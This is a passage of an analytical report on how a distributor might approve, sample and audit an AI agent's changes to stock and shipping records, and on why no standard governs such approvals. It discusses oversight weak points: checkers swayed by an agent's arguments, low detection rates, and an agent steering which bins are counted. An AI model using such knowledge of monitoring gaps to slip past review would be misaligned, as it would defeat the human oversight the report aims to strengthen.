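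People seem to question plans more than individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. This doesn't show that they find more errors in plans, because a user may reject a safe plan after changing her mind. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. They cite earlier research in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

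The main objection is that a plan can't foresee every case. NIST itself says agents can unpredictably try several paths to a goal. A commenter on NIST's post added that an agent may switch tools or pass work to another agent after a person approves the task. Even if each step is permitted, the work may no longer be what the person approved.

Strict limits partly answer this objection. If one of the 60 bins contains damaged parts that the plan doesn't mention, the executor can stop that transfer and ask for a new approval. Even if half the transfers needed a separate three-minute review, review would take 110 minutes in total instead of 180. But a manager who is tired of interruptions may write "move stock as needed" into the next plan, which would amount to a standing approval with almost no limits.

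Limits also don't help when the plan is wrong. If it sends all 60 transfers to an aisle that is too small, the executor will post every one. Plans are therefore best for repetitive changes that the company can easily undo, such as transfers within a building. For new delivery addresses, someone still has to contact each customer.

### What the approver's screen should show

An approval prompt often describes a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. "Post adjustment 812" is just as uninformative. For the $9,000 write-off, the checker's screen should show:

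- the part, the bin and the change in quantity, from 200 to 0
- the $9,000 expense, and any customer orders that would lose their stock
- the original count sheet, with who counted and when
- who started the request, and whether anyone has already refused it
- other recent write-offs of the same part
- the agent's assumptions, such as that no overflow stock exists.

Reviewers should be able to open the evidence easily from the review screen. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can compare a proposed quantity with a photograph of the count sheet beside it in seconds, while a page of the agent's reasoning takes longer to check and may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

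The screen could also hide the agent's explanation until the checker has looked at the count sheet and the stock record and entered the adjustment she thinks is right. She could then compare her adjustment with the agent's. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary.

Anthropic uses a similar idea for its automated checker, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's arguments for them. The checker performed worse when Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results. This finding is about a language model and may not apply to human supervisors, but hiding the agent's arguments from a supervisor is easy to try.

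Some platforms let the reviewer edit a proposal as well as approve it. If she changes a write-off from 200 parts to 180, she becomes the maker of the new version, and somebody else should approve it. Alternatively, the platform can let her reject the original proposal with a comment, so that the agent drafts a new one.

### Testing checkers with planted errors

The distributor can measure its checkers' attention by putting proposals with known errors into the queue, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Each planted proposal should look like any other on screen, but the executor needs a hidden list of them so it never posts one. Checkers should know that the company runs such tests but not when.

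Errors planted to test a checker should resemble mistakes the agent has made. A planted address change may lead a conscientious checker to phone a real customer about a move that nobody requested, so the tester could use a customer account created for the test.

Two planted errors a day would add six minutes to the checkers' work. If a checker catches 7 out of 10 in a five-day week, her true success rate could be from about 35% to 93% (with 95% confidence). Catching 35 out of 50 over five weeks would narrow that range to about 55% to 82%. A single week is therefore too short to compare two checkers fairly.

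The distributor should also compare results by position in the queue. If checkers catch 80% of planted errors in the first 20 requests and 40% after that, shorter sessions will probably help more than another training course.

### Counts, matches and reconciliations

Nobody reviews the other 920 daily changes before they take effect, so people can find errors only afterwards. A cycle count is the most direct way to check the quantities. Suppose the distributor has 5,000 bins and counts 50 each working day. Counting them all takes 100 working days, so on average 50 working days will pass between an error and the next count of that bin.

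The company can shorten the wait by counting expensive or fast-moving parts more often, and by adding bins to the count when the agent has recently adjusted their records. A fixed rule or a person should choose the bins. If the agent chose them, it might leave out a bin it wrongly believed was empty, and the count would miss that error.

A count compares the shelf with the record but doesn't show what caused a difference. Staff have to allow for parts that moved during the count and then trace the remaining difference through the log. A count can also miss an error. If the agent wrongly adds 20 parts to a bin's record and later wrongly removes 20, the record will be right again by the time someone counts. A count won't reveal a wrong delivery address either, because the goods have left the shelf and the record shows that they have.

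Comparing documents can find some of the errors that counts miss. In a three-way match, the company checks its purchase order, goods receipt and the supplier's invoice against each other before it pays. If it ordered 200 parts at $45 each, received 180 and got an invoice for 200, the match shows a $900 difference.

The match works only if the receipt is accurate. If the agent copied the figure of 200 from the supplier's delivery note and nobody counted the parts, all three documents will match and the company will pay for 20 parts it never received. In sales, the customer's order, the shipment confirmation and the invoice may likewise all show 200 parts while the goods are still in the warehouse, so someone should also check the carrier's record of what it collected.

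A reconciliation compares whole sets of records, such as a week's shipment confirmations and the carrier's collections. It should work in both directions. The distributor can find shipments that never left by checking each confirmation against the collections, and goods that left without a confirmation by checking each collection against the confirmations. The distributor should also review transfers that have been "in transit" for longer than the journey takes, because they can hide a shortage.

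COSO's examples of AI use include agents that run reconciliations and compile the results for review. If the agent that posted the shipments also prepares the reconciliation, the reviewer should get the carrier's data directly from the carrier and repeat some of the matching.

### What a random sample can show

Counts and matches cover only certain kinds of error, but a random sample can cover every type of change. The distributor could pick 30 of the 920 small changes at random each day and check them thoroughly, for a total of 600 after 20 working days. At five minutes each, the checks would take two and a half hours a day. Sampling about 3% of the small changes would catch few of the errors, but it would give a good estimate of how common they are.

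Suppose the checkers find no errors in the 600. Let p be the true share of changes that are wrong. The chance of choosing 600 correct changes in a row is (1 − p)^600. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.5%.

If the error rate were 0.5% or higher, an error-free sample of this size would turn up at most about 5% of the time. The distributor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%. For any error-free sample, this 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. At 0.5%, the agent could still be making four or five wrong small changes a day.

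This distributor's agent is wrong 2% of the time, so a sample of 600 would typically contain about 12 errors, and a sample with none would be surprising. If the checkers found all 12, the plausible range for the true error rate would be about 1% to 3.5%.

The calculation assumes that the checkers find every error in the sample. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the limit becomes roughly 0.5% ÷ d. At 70%, it rises to about 0.7%. At 13.6%, the detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, it rises to about 3.7%, so a clean sample would be compatible with an agent worse than the distributor's. At that detection rate, an agent with a 2% error rate would have almost a one-in-five chance of passing a 600-record sample with no errors found.

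Errors that come in groups also make a sample less informative. Suppose the agent works through count sheets in batches of 60, and misreading a sheet's layout spoils the whole batch. If the 600 sampled changes come from only 10 batches, the company has made about 10 independent observations. Up to about 26% of all batches could be bad, even though the sample contained no errors. Choosing changes from many days, warehouses and suppliers reduces this risk.

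The overall result may not apply to each type of change. If only 30 of the 600 are address changes, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for address changes is below about 10%. The distributor should take a separate sample of each type of change that could do serious damage.

The checker also has to select the changes at random, rather than picking the ones with complete paperwork. The company can't keep sampling until it gets 600 changes in a row without an error and then ignore the earlier errors, and it can't apply the result to a new model. The calculation counts all errors equally, so a low error rate could still include one very expensive mistake.

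### Errors that later review finds too late

Some errors cause most of their damage before a later check can find them. The PCAOB asks whether a review happens often enough to find misstatements before they have a material effect. The same question applies to errors that affect physical goods, but a review may have to find those within hours instead of months.

| Wrong change | Later check that could find it | When it becomes too late |
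|---|---|---|
| Write-off of parts that are in the next aisle | Cycle count | When the company has bought replacements |
| Receipt of 200 parts when 180 arrived | Cycle count | When the company has paid the supplier and can't prove the shortage |
| New delivery address from a forged email | Customer's complaint | When the truck leaves, or at the latest when the thief has the goods |
| Shipment confirmed on 31 December but never sent | Carrier's collection records | When the company publishes its accounts |
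| Reorder point of 50 instead of 500 | Review of changed settings | When a new order can't arrive before stock runs out |
| Solvent sent by an outside carrier without certification | Review of shipping papers | When the carrier collects it |

Suppose the part with the mistyped reorder point has just fallen to 500 units, the level at which the software should have ordered more. At 40 sales a day, the distributor has two and a half days to find the error and place an order before stock drops below 400. A daily review of changed settings would find the error in time, but a weekly one might not.

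Reviewers have more time to catch shipments that were confirmed before they left. If the distributor spends the first week of January comparing its last December shipments with the carrier's records, the accountants can correct revenue before anyone outside the company sees the accounts. If it waits until the spring, it may have to correct figures that lenders or investors have already used.

Once goods have shipped to a forged address, review can at best help the distributor recover them or make an insurance claim. A reviewer who checks a weekly sample of changes might still find that the agent accepts addresses from unverified emails, and the distributor could then stop the next theft.

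## Why no established standard exists

The distributor can't look up a federal rule on who must approve its agent's $9,000 write-off, as it can for who must certify a drum of solvent. However, several organisations have published relevant documents.

An established standard here means a finished document from a recognised body that deals specifically with approving agents' changes to business records. Companies and auditors must also commonly use it to judge whether a company's approvals are adequate. Either a law or a voluntary standard could qualify, but as of December 2026 none of the main candidates does.

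### COSO's guidance

COSO's February 2026 publication is the strongest candidate for a standard on the accounting side. It covers agents that post transactions and builds on COSO's 2013 framework. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) calls that framework the most commonly used for evaluating internal control over financial reporting.

COSO's February publication on generative AI is guidance and doesn't have the standing of its 2013 framework. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) explains that COSO's frameworks go through a formal process and set authoritative expectations, while its guidance helps companies apply them. According to KPMG, the publication doesn't update the 2013 framework, establish required controls or list every risk. Readers could easily mistake its advice for requirements, because COSO describes it as including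 "minimum control expectations".

COSO also leaves out much of what the distributor needs. It says it doesn't repeat established guidance on segregation of duties in ERP systems, although those controls remain necessary. It tells companies to separate configuring an agent from reviewing its output, but a company that wants a list of conflicting inventory duties, such as counting stock and posting the adjustment, has to use older guidance written for human users. That guidance is unlikely to explain whether two agents running on the same model count as two parties.

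Some of COSO's ideas are also provisional. It calls its definition of relying on AI a "working definition", chosen to fit an ongoing discussion among accountants. It also suggests that companies may have to redefine control failure, setting acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other qualities instead of a single pass or fail. The distributor might then decide that an agent with a 2% error rate is working as intended, but COSO doesn't say what error rate would be acceptable.

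### The SEC and the audit regulator

The SEC can write binding rules, but only for some companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* explains that the SEC's authority over accounting and auditing standards concerns the financial statements of public companies. Even a strict SEC rule on agents would therefore not cover a pallet sent to the wrong city unless the mistake affected the accounts.

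SEC staff have so far offered general advice. In June 2025, an acting deputy chief accountant named risk assessments and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as important safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), which represents US audit firms, reported that SEC staff at a conference that December stressed AI governance, and that speakers reminded auditors of the importance of human oversight in AI-driven controls. None of this advice specifies which changes need an approver.

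A year after the first of those remarks, the SEC's staff explained why they were not going further. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting* (2026) quotes Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, as saying that anything prescriptive or definitive would be hard to create, "given just the pace of change". For now, companies can use COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance on how management should report on internal control.

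The SEC also has an AI Task Force, set up in August 2025. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) describes its job as helping the agency develop and use AI tools itself, so the task force is not a sign that new rules are on the way.

The PCAOB is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind on technology. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that she called for guidance on how audit firms use AI. How their clients approve an agent's write-offs is a separate issue. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* reports that George Botic, the acting chair until February 2026, invited views on updating audit standards as companies and auditors use more AI.

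By 1 September, the PCAOB had closed its first public consultation on which standards and research to work on and had published a draft five-year plan for comment, according to CAQ (2026). A new audit standard would probably take much longer. It would bind auditors, so it would affect companies mainly through the evidence their auditors requested.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency, in a letter to the PCAOB, listed management's review of controls among the areas with "persistent evidence of audit challenges", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. If auditors still struggle to judge whether managers have properly reviewed their staff's work, they are unlikely to find it easier to judge reviews of an agent's output.

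### NIST's identity project

NIST's work on agent identity began with the concept paper of February 2026. Booth and colleagues suggested three possible uses of agents to study: office work, such as managing calendars and drafting policy documents; analysing and responding to security threats; and developing and deploying software. Stock and shipping were not among them, although the paper invited suggestions.

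The paper drew more than 600 responses by its April deadline. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, later put the number at around 650, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). NIST then published a blog post in August, a summary of the comments, and the ten design tenets in October. It also widened the project to include agents that act for consumers.

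The project was still at an early stage in mid-November. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", and a draft project description was still to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order told federal agencies to use for AI.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, also described the demonstration of agent identity controls as "planned".

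NIST's final product will be a practice guide that shows how it built a working example from commercial products and what it learned. The guide could help the distributor prove that a particular supervisor approved a write-off. It probably won't cover whether she was the right person to do so, because NIST has defined the project around identity and access.

In August, NIST also warned about consent fatigue among people who approve agents' requests, and wrote that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge". It expects best practices to come from the companies that build and use agents.

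### NIST's control overlays

A second NIST project, on overlays for *SP 800-53*, might eventually provide more guidance on separating duties. *SP 800-53* is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must use and other organisations may. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system.

NIST has proposed five control overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026, but the outline covers only predictive AI, such as a demand forecast. On 2 December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both agent overlays as proposed and offered no draft of either. The project was called *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* until NIST renamed it in the autumn.

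The catalogue already has a control on separation of duties, under which each organisation decides for itself which duties to separate and sets access rights accordingly. An agent overlay could add that a second copy of the same agent doesn't count as a separate party, but it is less likely to cover write-offs. The concept paper's example of an agent system was an office assistant that might create calendar entries, according to the government-contracting news site ExecutiveGov.

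### ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an established standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. Companies adopt it voluntarily, and an outside body can certify that they meet its requirements. The distributor could be certified for having a sound process for deciding how much its agent may write off, but the standard doesn't set that limit or assign approval of the loss to finance and approval of the damage to inventory control.

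Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding law on human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them, and so that those people remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most warehouse agents fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act because they aren't high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not adjusting stock or redirecting an order. A company could still unintentionally make its agent high-risk by also letting it assign picking work according to each worker's past behaviour, because the list covers some systems that allocate tasks to employees.

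The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 contains one strict rule on double approval. When certain systems identify someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can therefore require a second approver without setting a monetary limit, but they did so where a mistake could lead to someone's arrest, which is much more serious than an inventory error.

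Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach and to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as one that is high-stakes or irreversible. It also advises checking that human oversight keeps working. This is close to the advice the distributor needs, but it is voluntary and applies to every industry. The distributor would still have to decide whether releasing a truck is irreversible and who should approve it.

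*Control 2.8* is more specific than any of these documents about which people must be separate, but it is a GitHub user's project, not an established standard.

### One unapproved write-off

Suppose the distributor's agent writes off the 200 parts, worth $9,000, without a person's approval. The table shows whether this alone would breach each document.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who must follow it | Would the write-off breach it? |
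|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 and the PCAOB's AS 2201 | Law and audit standard | Companies that report to the SEC, and their auditors | Not by itself, though it could be evidence of a weak control |
| COSO's publication | Guidance | Nobody | It has no amount to exceed, so this depends on the company's own rules |
| NIST's identity project | Tenets published, practice guide to come | Nobody | The tenets bring people in when stakes rise, but the company judges the stakes |
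| NIST's agent overlays | Proposed | Nobody yet | There is no text to breach |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard | Companies that choose it or agree to it in a contract | Only if the company's own procedures required approval |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, with duties postponed | Providers of high-risk systems | No, because the agent isn't normally high-risk |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Nobody | It would go against the advice if the company had classed write-offs as high-stakes |

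In most rows, the answer depends on a rule that the distributor has to write itself. The quality of that rule depends on how careful the distributor is, and a careless one can write a rule so loose that its agent will never break it.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Several explanations for the lack of an established standard are plausible. Some have stronger evidence than others, and some explain only why nobody has set a dollar limit.

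**The technology changes faster than people can draft standards.** This explanation has the most direct support, because Dusza gave it as a reason for avoiding prescriptive guidance. NIST has met a similar difficulty. Its cybersecurity centre usually builds demonstrations from existing standards, and Galluzzo said that "normally, standards are in a much more mature place" when such work starts. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation also described identity and access management systems as still maturing, and said that people expect more detailed results from them than companies have put in place.

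COSO's publication shows how quickly details become outdated, as its sample inventory entry for an AI use lists GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The entry also records an owner, an objective, the data sources and how critical the use is, which would be just as useful with a newer model. The pace of change is therefore a good reason not to standardise a login protocol or a confidence score too early, but a weaker reason not to specify who may approve a write-off, since Clark and Wilson described that kind of separation of duties in 1987.

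**The work is unfinished.** NIST's timetable supports this explanation. More than 15 months after the overlay concept paper, NIST had published no draft of the agent overlays, and its identity project was less than a year old. If the explanation is right, part of the gap may close without anyone changing their mind about whether to regulate. It doesn't explain the lack of a standard for inventory and shipping, though, because none of the unfinished documents is specifically about them.

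Responsibility for a single bad shipment can be divided among several bodies, with no one set of rules or advice covering the whole decision to release the truck. If the agent sends solvent to a forged address on 31 December, PHMSA's rules cover the shipping paper, NIST's advice covers the agent's access, and accounting rules determine whether the sale belongs in that year.

Each body states its own scope, so the division of responsibility among them is well documented. That this division caused the lack of a standard is an inference, and a single regulator might have been just as slow. The bodies also cross these boundaries when they choose to. COSO, whose sponsors are accounting and auditing associations, discusses prompt injection, and NIST asked how to link an agent's action to a human's approval.

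**Companies tolerate different amounts of risk.** COSO ties its measures to each organisation's appetite for risk, and Deloitte recommends adjusting human review, approval and segregation of duties to each use of AI. The distributor's calculations also support this, with break-even thresholds that ranged from $270 to $3,750. Differences in risk tolerance are a strong explanation for the lack of a standard amount, but they don't explain the lack of a standard method, because two companies can choose different limits and still use the same definition of a separate approver.

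**Most stock errors are immaterial.** If $500,000 would be material to the distributor's accounts, the $9,000 write-off is only 1.8% of that amount. Accounting bodies might reasonably spend their time on larger problems, but this is conjecture, because none of the bodies discussed here has given it as a reason. It also can't explain the lack of a standard from security bodies such as NIST, which don't use accounting materiality to choose their projects.

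**Loss data are scarce.** No trial or benchmark described so far measures wrong stock changes in a working warehouse. Whether this has delayed a standard is also conjecture. COSO and Singapore's authority both published general guidance without such data, but a specific limit, such as a maximum error rate of 1%, would be very hard to defend without it.

The lack of a standard may in turn keep the data scarce. If one company counts every wrong change and another counts only the ones that customers complain about, nobody can combine their figures.

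### The case against a new standard

Many accountants and security specialists think existing principles cover agents. A company must still authorise spending, keep accurate records and prevent unauthorised use of its stock, whether a person or an agent posts the entry. If an agent proposes and approves the same write-off, an auditor can recognise the problem without a new standard.

NIST took a similar position on security in its August post. It described shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access as the same problems that have troubled identity systems for decades, and said that solutions will build on established practice. Most respondents seem to agree. Galluzzo said the community was divided over whether standards should evolve or change radically, and that the larger group favoured evolution. Some commenters on the post objected. One argued that permissions control what an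 agent can access but not what it does with that access.

Accounting firms are already adapting the older principles. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* describes direct human review for high-risk work and a lighter check, mainly of exceptions, for structured, lower-risk work. Without waiting for a standard, the distributor could require direct review for write-offs and the lighter check for transfers within a building.

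Fixed limits would also suit few companies. If a standard required human approval for any change above $1,000, a distributor of aircraft engines would have to approve nearly everything, and its reviewers would soon stop reading the requests. A distributor of screws could comply even while its agent marked thousands of stocked bins as empty without approval.

A detailed standard might make controls worse. A company could satisfy a "two approvals" rule by giving one agent two accounts, and its certification would make a customer or lender less likely to ask about its approvals. Compliance would cost small firms more relative to their size. A standard written around current products could also discourage companies from adopting better ones.

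The arguments against fixed amounts are convincing, but the claim that existing principles are enough is less so, because those principles depend on terms that are unclear when applied to agents. Everyone agrees that a checker should be independent of the maker, but one company may conclude that a second agent with different instructions is independent, while another insists on a different model or a person. Both can truthfully say that they segregate duties, so a lender would learn very little from comparing their statements.

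The law has a similar difficulty with delegation. Speakers at a conference session on liability noted that the large body of law on acting for someone else was written with people such as estate agents in mind. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on the panel, welcomed the industry's work on evidence of what AI agents do but said that regulation would be needed in the long term, according to Biometric Update.

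In *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, the auditors Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner argue that companies need an industrywide standard with a common language, and they present COSO's guidance as a step towards one. They say that only 25% of organisations report having a fully implemented AI governance program and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents.

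These figures don't show that a standard would help. Companies may lack a governance program because they have barely started using AI or haven't spent the money, and they may define "mature" differently. The three writers work at Deloitte, which sells advice on putting COSO's guidance into practice. They say the guidance is most useful when companies don't treat it as prescriptive, so the standard they have in mind would leave many decisions to each company.

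### What a standard could fix without setting amounts

Accounting has useful standards with no dollar figures. The PCAOB defines a material weakness without naming a sum, and auditors of very different companies can use the definition. A standard for agents could take the same approach and let the distributor choose between $1,000 and $2,000.

A standard could most usefully define what counts as a separate party. It could count agents with the same model, instructions and information as one party, and treat a person who starts a request through an agent as the maker of that request. Two agents on different models are harder to classify, because nobody has measured how often they make the same mistakes with stock records. Until someone does, the standard could require a company to disclose what its maker and checker have in common and to test the pair on real errors.

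A standard could also set the minimum contents of an approval record, including the evidence that the approver saw. According to Biometric Update's conference report, the market still has to work out what evidence to require and when. The vendor iProov has released open-source software called the Human Approval and Presence Specification, which uses checks such as a live face scan to show that a person approved an action. A face scan can prove that a supervisor was present but not that she opened the count sheet, so a standard would need to cover both.

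A standard could require companies to document how they set approval thresholds without prescribing the thresholds themselves. A company would have to record the error rate it had measured for each type of change, the loss it was prepared to accept, the cumulative limit and who agreed to that limit. It would also have to explain how it controls changes that have no price, such as changes to reorder points. An auditor could then challenge the company's reasoning without arguing that some other number was correct.

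A standard could also list the events that suspend an agent's standing approval until someone retests it, such as a change of model or the addition of a tool that can write to records. If every customer needed advance notice of model changes to comply, suppliers would have a reason to provide it, whereas a small distributor asking alone might not get it.

A standard could also define how to count errors. Companies could report the number of wrong changes per 1,000 of each type, how they chose the sample, how thoroughly they checked it and what the errors cost. A trade association could collect these figures without publishing the companies' names. After a year or two, a distributor could base its first limit on other warehouses' results instead of an arbitrary figure such as 2%.
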